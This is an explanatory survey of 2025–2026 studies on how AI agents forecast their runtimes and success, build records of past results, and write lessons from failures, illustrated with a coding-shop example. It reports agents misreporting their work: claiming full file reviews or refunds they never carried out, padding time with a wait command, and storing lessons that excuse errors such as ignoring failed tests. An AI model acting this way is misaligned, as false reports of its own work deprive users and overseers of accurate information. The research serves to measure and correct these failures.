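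Runtime forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. A factor of 2 means forecasting 5 or 20 minutes for a task that takes 10. Most forecasts were too long. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median runtime was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

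Much of Sol's error was a consistent bias. Its forecasts rose almost in proportion to its actual runtimes but were about three times too long, so a developer could make them much more accurate by dividing them by three. This is the same kind of correction as recalibrating a success forecast.

Knowing how long a task will take is also different from keeping to a schedule. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work for a set time, it typically missed by a factor of only 1.18. In Nelson and Narens's terms, its control was better than its monitoring. In 14 of the 158 classified Astra runs, though, the agent appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait until the time was up.

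Estimates made afterwards were much better, as long as the agent could see evidence of how much time had passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long it had taken on finished runs of 23 tasks. Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07, where 1 is exact. When they removed timestamps, reported durations and other time cues from the transcript, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6.

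The agents therefore seem to have read the time from their transcripts, much as another reader could. Command-line tools constantly print the time in file listings, test reports and logs. In an earlier set of runs in Claude Code, the number of events in the transcript correlated slightly better with runtime (0.91) than the agent's own estimates did (0.86).

The version without time cues also left out the model's encrypted reasoning, which complicates the comparison. On exam questions, an agent may spend most of its time thinking, so this omission removes much of the evidence of how long it worked. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from those questions. Without them, the typical errors were a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

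The agents also differed in whether they admitted they couldn't tell. Without time cues, Astra at first gave no number in 29 of 46 replies, and gave a best estimate only when asked again. Sol gave a number every time, and its numbers were the least accurate. Scoring only the numbers misses this difference, which matters to anyone relying on the answer.

Earlier models did worse, even on short tasks. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to forecast their runtimes on 68 tasks, most of which took seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated their runtimes, and their forecasts had no significant relation to the actual times.

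Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. They did very well on random pairs, where the difference was often large. On 11 pairs chosen because the task that looked harder was quicker, GPT-5 got only two right. It appears to have judged by how difficult a task sounded. In a small set of longer tasks, GPT-4o gave its time as 30 seconds when it had worked for 10 minutes.

The newer agents seem far better at recalling their runtimes, but their transcripts were full of clock readings. With those readings removed, Sol's error was about as large as the errors Garikaparthi reports for older models. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but access to a clock may explain much of the apparent progress. A team that wants to know how long its agent worked can check the software's own timer.

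### Whether newer models predict success better

Most results on success forecasts come from models released in 2025. There is less evidence on 2026 models, but it suggests that overconfidence has decreased in some settings without disappearing.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for forecasts before any work on two sets of command-line tasks. They tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, and two small models:

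| Model | Overconfidence, OpenThoughts-TBLite | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 was much less overconfident than the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study. But it also succeeded much more often, on 73% of single attempts at the TBLite tasks, which left less room for overconfidence. An agent that always estimates its chance of success at 85% is 63 points too high on a benchmark where it solves 22% of the tasks, but only 12 points too high where it solves 73%, even though it is no better at judging its own abilities.

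The Brier scores support this caution. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have received by always forecasting 73%, its actual success rate. A developer with a record of the model's past results would have done at least as well as the model's own task-by-task forecasts.

Forecasts of success may depend little on which model makes them. On one task involving secure web connections, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated its own chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both models may have judged how manageable the task sounded, which gave a roughly accurate forecast only for the stronger one.

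Suvarna and colleagues found better evidence that models can judge attempts after they are finished. They asked each model to score 32 finished attempts at the same task, all by Qwen3.5-9B. On TBLite, a randomly chosen attempt would succeed 42% of the time, while the attempt GLM-5.2 rated highest succeeded 65% of the time. A perfect judge would have reached 85%. GLM-5.2 could not have done this by recognising which tasks were hard, because all the attempts it compared were at the same task. Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, reached 54%.

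Closed models from 2026 show a less uniform pattern. In preliminary experiments, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and documentation, and then estimate their own scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

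Opus 5 may have been more cautious, but another possible explanation is that its work often scored close to 100%, which left little room to overestimate. It estimated 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On a much harder program, the source code of the PHP language, Opus 5 and Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly but still estimated about 70%, when the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%. So Opus 5 underestimated its best work and greatly overestimated some of its worst, as happens when an agent's estimates vary less than its results.

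An agent's report of its own actions can also be misleading, even though the transcript records them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight closed and four open-weight models on jobs that required them to review every file in a set. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had. At the shop, a statement such as "I ran the full suite" should therefore come from the software's command log, not the agent's summary.

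None of these studies collected success forecasts from the strongest closed models of late 2026. Such a test would be most informative on work that those models still often fail. One possible test set is the 69 long coding jobs in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which an agent keeps building on its own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 56.8% of the steps but got every step right in only 18.5% of its attempts. An agent that predicted its success on a whole job from its success rate on single steps would be badly overconfident.

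## Estimating one's abilities from a record of past work

An agent can estimate its chance of succeeding at a task from its past results as well as from the task's description. If it has fixed 40 of its last 100 date bugs, 40% is a sensible first estimate for the next one, even if the bug report makes it sound easy. A capability profile can be a list of such rates, one for each kind of task. To build and use one, the agent has to label each past task as a success or a failure, work out the success rate for each kind of task, and apply those rates to new tasks.

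Each step can fail separately. The agent may label the sales report a success because it never saw the failed test. It may have correct labels for 100 bugs but miscount them. Or it may correctly count that it fixed 80% of last year's bugs, but that rate is a poor guide if most of them were spelling mistakes and the next bug is a fault in the payment system.

### Labelling past results

The easiest label to collect is the agent's own statement that it has finished. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared such statements with what had changed in the database, using 9,876 customer-service runs from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent claimed success, for example by announcing a refund it had never made. An agent that fixes 60 of 100 bugs and reports half of its failures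 as successes would record a success rate of 80%.

The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. Advani thinks such checks may discourage false claims, but this was the only set of tasks that had them.

Having another model read the transcript is of limited help. Advani tried five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, but it was trained on runs with verified outcomes. A team that has verified outcomes can use them directly as labels.

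### Adding up the labels

Models can also lose track of a total in a long text. On *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark for combining information spread across a long context, GPT-5's score fell from 85.6 at 8,000 tokens to 46.4 at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.9 to 62.4.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count a row of identical symbols. The typical model lost the exact count at about 50 symbols and the best at 627, and turning on reasoning didn't raise the median. Identical symbols are unusually hard to count because a model can't tie a note such as "30 so far" to a particular place in the row. The three models tested on tasks with a running value they could write down kept track for much longer. Past bugs have ticket numbers, so an agent that lists them one by one should count them more reliably than these results suggest.

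Ordinary software doesn't have this problem. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), software kept a running summary of the records while the model read them. On 174 matched questions, this raised accuracy by 63 percentage points for a Qwen model and 56 for Gemma 4, compared with having the model work from the full text.

### Rebuilding a profile from users' replies

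Many agents never receive test results, only replies from users. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well the abilities of 18 models can be reconstructed from such replies. Each model completed 50 sessions of 50 turns. In each turn, it answered a multiple-choice question from one of 20 subjects, such as anatomy or formal logic, and a simulated user responded.

Each user was an expert in three subjects and had instructions to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones in those subjects. In other subjects, the user might accept a wrong answer or sound unsure. When Qwen-Plus gave a wrong answer about how many Americans value free media, one user replied, "I see, thank you for the information."

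At the end of each session, Yin and colleagues compared the estimated accuracy in each subject with the measured accuracy. They call their score Capability Boundary Fidelity (CBF):

```
CBF = 1 − mean over subjects of |estimated accuracy − measured accuracy|
```

A perfect profile scores 1, and one that is off by 20 percentage points on average scores 0.8. The benchmark has five levels, which differ in the information available for the profile. These are the average scores for three of the models:

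| Level | Source of the profile | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50% for every subject | 0.570 | 0.562 | 0.740 |
| L1 | Model's guess, without any history | 0.858 | 0.316 | 0.670 |
| L2 | Model's reading of the users' replies | 0.844 | 0.414 | 0.732 |
| L2 | Software's count of replies, by subject | 0.612 | 0.598 | 0.741 |
| L2 | Software's single average of all replies | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.715 |
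| L3 | Software's count of verified results | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| L4 | Model's repetition of the correct rates | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

L3 scores 1 by construction because it counts the same results that define the right answer. L4 does test the models, and all 18 got a perfect score, so they can report their success rates when given them.

The models did much worse when they had to work out the rates from users' replies. Their scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.84 and averaged 0.67, an error of about 33 percentage points. For 15 of the 18 models, the guess made without any history was more accurate than the profile based on the replies. Some of those guesses were too low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 93% of the questions correctly but underestimated its accuracy by 68 points on average. The 18 models included Claude Opus 4.7, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

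Software that counted the replies by subject did poorly too. On 14 of the 18 models, assigning one overall average to every subject was more accurate than any of four subject-by-subject methods, two of which also estimated how reliable the users were.

A shortage of labels probably explains much of this. Yin and colleagues used fixed rules to classify each reply as positive, negative or unclear, and got a usable label for only about 5% to 16% of answers, or two to eight labels per session to cover up to 20 subjects. The counting methods left their estimate at 50% for any subject without labels, which is 43 points too low for a model that is right 93% of the time. The overall average was closer to the truth for those subjects. For the shop, this suggests using the agent's overall success rate as the starting estimate for a kind of bug it has never tried.

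The rules caused part of the shortage because they missed confirmations such as "that was accurate". With broader rules, the overall average still came first, but on 11 models instead of 14.

Missing labels lowered CBF more than wrong ones did. When Yin and colleagues combined each model's 50 sessions and counted by subject, the average CBF was 0.852. Correcting every wrong label raised it to 0.886, and labelling every answer raised it to 1. The available labels can also be a biased sample. Only 50% of Qwen-Max's labelled answers were correct, compared with 79% of all its answers, because the rules missed many confirmations. The shop's labels could be similarly biased if users write back only when a report is still wrong.

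In another test, Yin and colleagues separated adding up from labelling by giving three models correct labels for 398 questions and asking for the accuracy in each subject. GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.995, so both had little trouble with the totals at this length. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 0.835.

Then they reversed 30% of the labels at random. GPT-5.5's score fell to 0.715, and an exact count by software scored about the same, 0.718. More accurate counting can't correct for random label errors, which make a high success rate look closer to 50%. An agent that succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks would appear to succeed on only 68, because 30% of its 95 successes would be recorded as failures and 30% of its 5 failures as successes.

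### How a flat profile can score well

Like the constant forecast of 0.4 for date bugs, an overall average can score well without giving any information about strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the shop has measured its agent's success rate on four kinds of bug, and two profiles are available:

| Kind of bug | Measured | Flat profile | Pessimistic profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 95% | 80% | 75% |
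| Search | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Payment | 75% | 80% | 55% |
| Date | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| **CBF** | | **0.875** | **0.80** |

The flat profile has the higher score, but the developer can't use it to decide which fixes to review first. The pessimistic profile's estimates are 20 points too low for all four kinds, but their order and the gaps between them are right, so adding 20 points to each estimate would correct them all.

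Yin and colleagues therefore also report a shape error, which removes the average from both the estimates and the results before comparing them:

```
shape error = mean over subjects of
              |(estimate − average estimate) − (result − average result)|
```

The pessimistic profile has a shape error of 0, and the flat one has 0.125. A flat profile's shape error is the spread in the agent's real abilities, so a useful profile must have a lower one. Over all 50 sessions combined, only five of the 18 models had a lower shape error than a flat profile when guessing without any history, and the margins were small. GPT-5.5, one of the five, had a shape error of 0.042, compared with 0.051 for the flat profile.

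Feedback based on averages can hide the same weakness. *REHEARSE* (2025) gives a model a record of quiz answers to read before it states its confidence on new questions. In the first three rounds, the model is wrong at 80% confidence, right at 85% and right at 40%. Its average confidence is 68% and its accuracy is 67%, so the record includes the feedback "Your confidence is well calibrated." But the model is twice as confident in its wrong answer as in one of its right ones.

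### Applying the totals to new tasks

A profile that describes past results accurately may still predict new ones badly. Yin and colleagues tested this with six Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which answered questions as agents with access to tools. The first four questions in each subject supplied the profile, and the next four tested it. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

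| Model | Overall average | Count by subject, with tools | Count by subject, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.0 | 30.8 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 25.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 | 19.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.6 | 17.1 | 26.7 |

Counting by subject clearly beat the overall average for two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. For Qwen2.5-14B, a count adjusted towards 50% came out ahead by only 0.2 points. The overall average was best for the other three.

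Four questions are very few for building a profile or testing it. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 75%, its score on four questions will differ from that by 16 percentage points on average, so even a forecast of exactly 75% would look fairly inaccurate. The experiment can therefore show only that four results are often too few to reveal differences between subjects, not that those differences are useless for prediction.

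The last column shows that, for all six models, profiles built from answers given without tools predicted answers given with tools worse than the overall average did. An agent should therefore be tested again when it gains a new tool, as it should after any other change.

The record also has to group tasks by the features that affect an agent's success. Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, describes a coding agent that does well on short, separate edits but fails at long debugging jobs. A single success rate for "coding" would underestimate the agent on edits and overestimate it on debugging. In a system that assigns each task to one of several agents, Qiao kept separate rates according to a task's difficulty, its need for tools, and whether its steps depended on one another. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, the agents solved 31.4% of tasks, compared with 22.3% when the system used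 fixed rates for each skill. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models.

Dividing date bugs into narrower categories, such as summer-time bugs and leap-year bugs, makes each success rate more relevant to the next task but bases it on fewer results.

### Learning from paid successes and failures

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could learn about their abilities from feedback that was immediate and always correct. In their second experiment, a model acted as a contractor and was offered nine short Python tasks, one at a time. For each, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the model's context, and they explained in the prompt that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

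They ran 512 such sequences for each model. Half of the tasks were feasible, so a model that accepted every contract would make no profit on average, and neither would one that declined them all. A model with perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half, as a perfect judge would, and its profits had risen. But its AUROC had not improved, so it was no better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnet models, and several smaller models became worse at ranking the tasks.

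Declining contracts helps here because it lets the model use a ranking it already had. A model that declined them at random would still earn nothing on average. Recalibration likewise let the date-bug agent use its existing ranking. The agent's AUROC did not change, but it made the shop more money by skipping the four bugs it was least likely to fix.

None of the models lowered its estimates enough to correct its overconfidence. Each model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though half of the tasks were impossible. Acceptance rates fell much more than the estimates did, because the models took a risk only when their estimate was some margin above the break-even point of 50%. This caution partly offset their overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found that the decisions were roughly rational for a cautious contractor who believed the models' estimates.

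The test was probably easier than real contract work in one respect. For most of the models, it included only tasks that all of them had solved or all of them had failed, which left out borderline cases. On the other hand, as in the first experiment, the models had to decide without hidden reasoning, and stronger models released since then may learn more from the same experience.

A model also learned the result of a contract only if it accepted the contract, so the selective labels problem applies here too. An agent that becomes too cautious about date bugs after two failures will stop collecting the evidence that could correct its excess caution.

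### Keeping the tally outside the model

For the shop, the safest approach is to have software record each verified result, calculate the success rates, and give them to the agent. The agent then doesn't have to recall whether or how often it succeeded. It only has to read the numbers, which every model in Yin and colleagues' study could do.

Qiao's system keeps a tally of this kind. It uses the agent's stated estimate as a weak starting point, worth a small number of imaginary results, κ, and adds the real ones:

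```
a     = κ × stated estimate + successes
b     = κ × (1 − stated estimate) + failures
mean  = a / (a + b)
score = mean − 0.5 × √( a×b / ((a+b)² × (a+b+1)) )
```

The score is the mean minus a penalty for thin evidence. Suppose the coding agent claims it can fix 90% of date bugs, κ is 2, and it then fixes four out of ten. The mean is 48% and the score is 41%. If it goes on to fix 40 out of 100, the mean is 41% and the score is 39%, so the original claim has little effect. For a kind of task with no results yet, the system can borrow the equivalent of up to two results from a similar kind.

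Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, use a simpler rule that gives recent results more weight:

```
new rate = old rate + 0.1 × (result − old rate)      # result is 1 or 0
```

One failure lowers a success rate of 0.90 to 0.81. Old results gradually lose their influence, which is useful if the agent is changing, but the rate never settles completely.

Their system combines this rate with the agent's stated confidence in the particular task, and passes the task to another agent if the result is too low. With three agents built on GPT-4, it answered 82.4% of 700 test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 79.2% when the rates stopped updating, and to 78.1% without the stated confidence. These are small differences on an old model, but they suggest that an agent's confidence in a particular task can add information that its record lacks. The record gives the same success rate for every date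 bug, but the agent can at least notice whether a complaint involves a single report or the whole calendar.

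## How an agent explains a failure and writes the lesson

A tally of verified results can show that the coding agent fixes four in ten date bugs, but not why it fails on the other six. To write a lesson, the night session has to name a cause, and a single failed run is rarely enough to identify it. A model that has to name one anyway may give a plausible but false explanation.

### One failure, several possible causes

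*DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in agents' transcripts, counts a step as a root cause only if the agent could have done something better at that point and doing so, with the rest of the work continuing from there, would have turned the failure into a success.

At the shop, two steps pass this test. The agent added a fixed hour, which suggests a lesson about time zones, and it replied before running the full suite, which suggests a lesson about testing. We can't tell from the transcript which lesson would prevent more failures. *DeFA* picks the step that explains the failure most directly, but a model makes that choice by reading, without anyone rerunning the task with the step changed.

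Experts also disagree about causes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists marked the steps responsible for failure in the logs of 289 runs by teams of agents. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, because they had different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. Long runs make the problem harder. A run may contain hundreds of steps, and finding the decisive one can take a lot of knowledge of the subject (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026).

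When researchers sampled several diagnoses from a model, the diagnoses covered many of the specialists' differing views. The night session could also sample several diagnoses and give the developer a list of possible causes to test, though agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were correct.

What a model blames for a failure also depends on its role. People who did a task tend to blame circumstances when it fails, while people who watched tend to blame the person who did it. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Given the same transcript of work on the sales report, the night session may blame a slow test server if the prompt presents the work as its own, but careless testing if the prompt presents it as another agent's.

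### Reflections that repeat a false diagnosis

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for false diagnoses in the public logs of Reflexion, which has an agent reflect between attempts at the same task. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. On 50 tasks it failed at least once and wrote a reflection. Dixit and colleagues measured how often it repeated itself:

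```
repetition rate = reflections at least 85% similar to an earlier one
                  / all reflections after the first
```

The rate was 0.5 or more on 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those tasks, and none named the task's object. One task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the software restated the correct task before every attempt.

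Leaving out the object is a crude sign of a false diagnosis, because good advice such as "open the drawers first" also leaves it out. The tomato case is clear, however, because the agent stored a false account of its task and kept using it even though the correct description was in its context.

Repetition might also just mean that a task is hard. To check, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two of them in one attempt each, compared with seven and eight attempts in the old logs. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14.

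Dixit and colleagues conclude that the stored reflections did harm on the two tasks, but the evidence is weak. The original runs also began with an empty memory and failed, so the quick successes may be partly due to chance or to a changed version of the model. The result for the other 14 tasks is also hard to interpret, because the paper reports an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks in the old logs but counts none of them as solved when it compares remedies.

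A later model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but still solved only the same two tasks. Its average repetition rate was 0.53, not far below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.64. On one task, it copied text from its numbered plans into the commands, and the simulation rejected every step for nine attempts in a row. Both models are far behind current ones, which may not confuse a mug with a tomato.

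### Pass/fail feedback, unit tests and extracted errors

Dixit and colleagues think the underlying problem is feedback that says only "pass" or "fail". A unit test names the check that failed, which gives the model something specific to explain. They compared four sets of Reflexion logs:

| Tasks | Feedback | Share of tasks where reflection got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | Pass or fail | 82% (55 of 67) |
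| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | Pass or fail | 46% (46 of 100) |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Pass or fail | 32% (16 of 50) |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Unit tests | 17% (4 of 23) |

The pattern fits the explanation, but the tasks differ in much more than their feedback. The measure also differs, since "stuck" on HotpotQA means the agent never answered the question correctly in seven attempts. The wording of the WebShop reflections is stronger evidence. More than half of the repeated ones described the mistake, such as clicking on the wrong item, without identifying which requirement the item failed to meet.

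As a remedy, Dixit and colleagues had ordinary software find the errors. A parser searched the transcript for repeated commands and for commands that got the response "Nothing happens". It added these to the reflection prompt along with the task, and the model had to explain those specific failures.

The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The first improvement is unsurprising because the new prompt restated the task and told the model to name exact objects. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than without memory. On the four programming problems where reflection had got stuck, the agent solved two, the same number as before, and failed one it had previously solved.

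Extracted errors seem most useful for keeping a diagnosis tied to what happened. If the agent reads in the night session that the test expected 15 July and got 14 July, it has little reason to blame a slow server, but it still has to work out that the fixed hour was wrong. A parser also finds nothing when a mistake produces no error, as when the agent's two winter tests passed.

### Lessons that endorse the mistake

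An agent can identify exactly which step failed and still treat that step as valid. Suppose an airline doesn't accept travel certificates as payment for changing a booking. An agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects it. The agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try the certificate again.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-confirmation trap" for cases where an agent makes an error during a task and the stored lesson then recommends or excuses it. The term doesn't cover accurate records of failures or new errors that arise only while the model is writing the lesson.

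Their remedy separates three jobs. Two different models each attempt the task twice. A third model, which has not attempted it, compares the four transcripts and writes candidate lessons. The two models that did the task then vote on each lesson separately, and the software stores only those that both approve. Three people who did not know which method had produced each lesson checked the results on retail customer-service tasks with at least one failed attempt:

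| How the lesson was written | Stored lessons that endorsed an error |
|---|---|
| By the agent, after one attempt | 22% |
| With ReasoningBank, after one attempt | 16% |
| With ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts | 11% |
| Separate executors, writer and reviewers | 5% |

Zhu and colleagues don't say how many lessons each percentage is based on, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The fall from 16% to 11% makes sense, though, because several attempts allow some comparisons that a single failure doesn't. If the agent pays with a gift card in one attempt and succeeds, the order of the steps is a much less convincing explanation for the failure.

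Reviewers who remove wrong lessons also discard some correct ones. In one pool, 80 of every 100 candidate lessons were correct. Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson kept about 66 correct lessons and 2 wrong ones, and discarded 14 correct ones. Either reviewer alone would have let through 6 to 8 wrong lessons but discarded only 8 to 10 correct ones. Requiring both approvals suits an organization where a false lesson could reach every agent overnight.

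The reviewers are the same models that made the original mistakes, and they judge each lesson from the transcripts without testing it. Their prompt also puts older lessons in the same field as the airline's or shop's rules, so a reviewer could mistake a false lesson for policy.

Zhu and colleagues also tested what a bad lesson does once it is in memory. They chose new tasks for which the software retrieved a lesson that endorsed an error, and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions:

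| Lesson in memory | Agent made the same error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

These are selected cases, so they don't measure the harm that bad lessons do on average. The agent still made the error 30% of the time without the lesson, which may be why correcting the lesson worked better than deleting it.

### How an error outlives its lesson

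Deleting a lesson also leaves behind the transcripts of work done under it. If the lesson was to ignore failed tests when the server is slow, the transcripts still show the agent doing so and finishing its work. An agent that later reviews these transcripts may infer the same rule.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They found links between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with it but don't prove it. Their alternative stores only transcripts and outcomes. Before each task, the software retrieves similar past runs, and the model either uses them directly or writes advice from them, which the software discards afterwards. This method had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. It stops a false lesson from being loaded again, but the transcripts can still contain the error.

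Du calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory and warns that it gets worse the longer an agent runs. Checking each new entry against the existing ones may not help. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote answers to factual questions into a store that never deleted anything. When most entries were already false, a consistency filter raised the false share to about 99%. Labels showing where entries came from helped only when they were related to whether the entries were true. The experiments used simple facts and random retrieval, so the figures don't apply directly to lessons. But at the shop, the label "passed the full suite" would be more useful than "written by the night session".

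### Lessons drawn from luck

A correct account of what happened can still lead to a bad lesson if the outcome was due to chance. Suppose the coding agent runs the full suite and the test server happens to crash, so the user waits an hour for a reply. Running the suite was still the right decision, but the lesson written in the night session may be to skip it next time.

People, too, tend to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey described this outcome bias in 1988. Fischhoff had shown in 1975 that an outcome seems more predictable once people know it.

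*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance outcomes affect later decisions through the lessons models write. Each of 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, one had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool because of its record, and the tool failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson about this run, following a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions for failed attempts. In a new session, the same model read the log, the result of the earlier run and the lesson, then named the tool it would call first next time.

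One more failure barely changes a tool's success rate in such a log. A tool that has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs drops from 84.2% to 83.8%, while the other tool's rate might be 60%. Yet across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson from a run in which the better tool had failed. It did so in 0.4% of cases after reading either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a run in which the better tool had succeeded. Every session saw the same log, so the lesson contained no new evidence about the tools.

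Nakayashiki's main measure subtracts the effect of simply hearing about the failure:

```
effect = (matching lesson: after failure − after success)
         − (irrelevant note: after failure − after success)
       = (11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%)
       = 11.2 percentage points
```

The lesson mattered only when the agent also read that the earlier run had failed. When it read that the run had succeeded, the same lesson led it to choose the worse tool in just 0.2% of cases. The agent never saw a second mention of the failure without advice, so repetition may explain part of the effect.

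The models varied widely around this average. This table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns are for lessons written under changed instructions, described below.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Standard lesson | With note on decision quality | With option to change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
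| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
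| **Average** | **0.4%** | **11.6%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** |

For the three Claude models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the data rule out an effect of 10 percentage points or more, but smaller effects remain possible. The estimates for Haiku 5.5 and Luna were 4.7 and 3.1 points. In the other six models, lessons carried the chance failure forward, with effects from 10.5 points for Grok 4.7 to 35.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model read its own lessons, so the results don't show whether a model wrote bad advice or applied reasonable advice badly.

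Some models recognised that the failure was bad luck. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 wrote, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", and advised keeping the more reliable tool.

The effect was 4.2 points for the half of the tasks where the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points for the half without it. Without the note, a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, so choosing the other tool might be sensible caution. Developers may be able to avoid some bad lessons by recording what they know about the causes of failures.

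Lucky successes did much less damage. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the agent chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, ReasoningBank's instructions call for concrete recovery procedures, which implies that something needs to change. After a lucky success, the log also contains evidence against the worse tool.

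### Judging the decision and allowing no change

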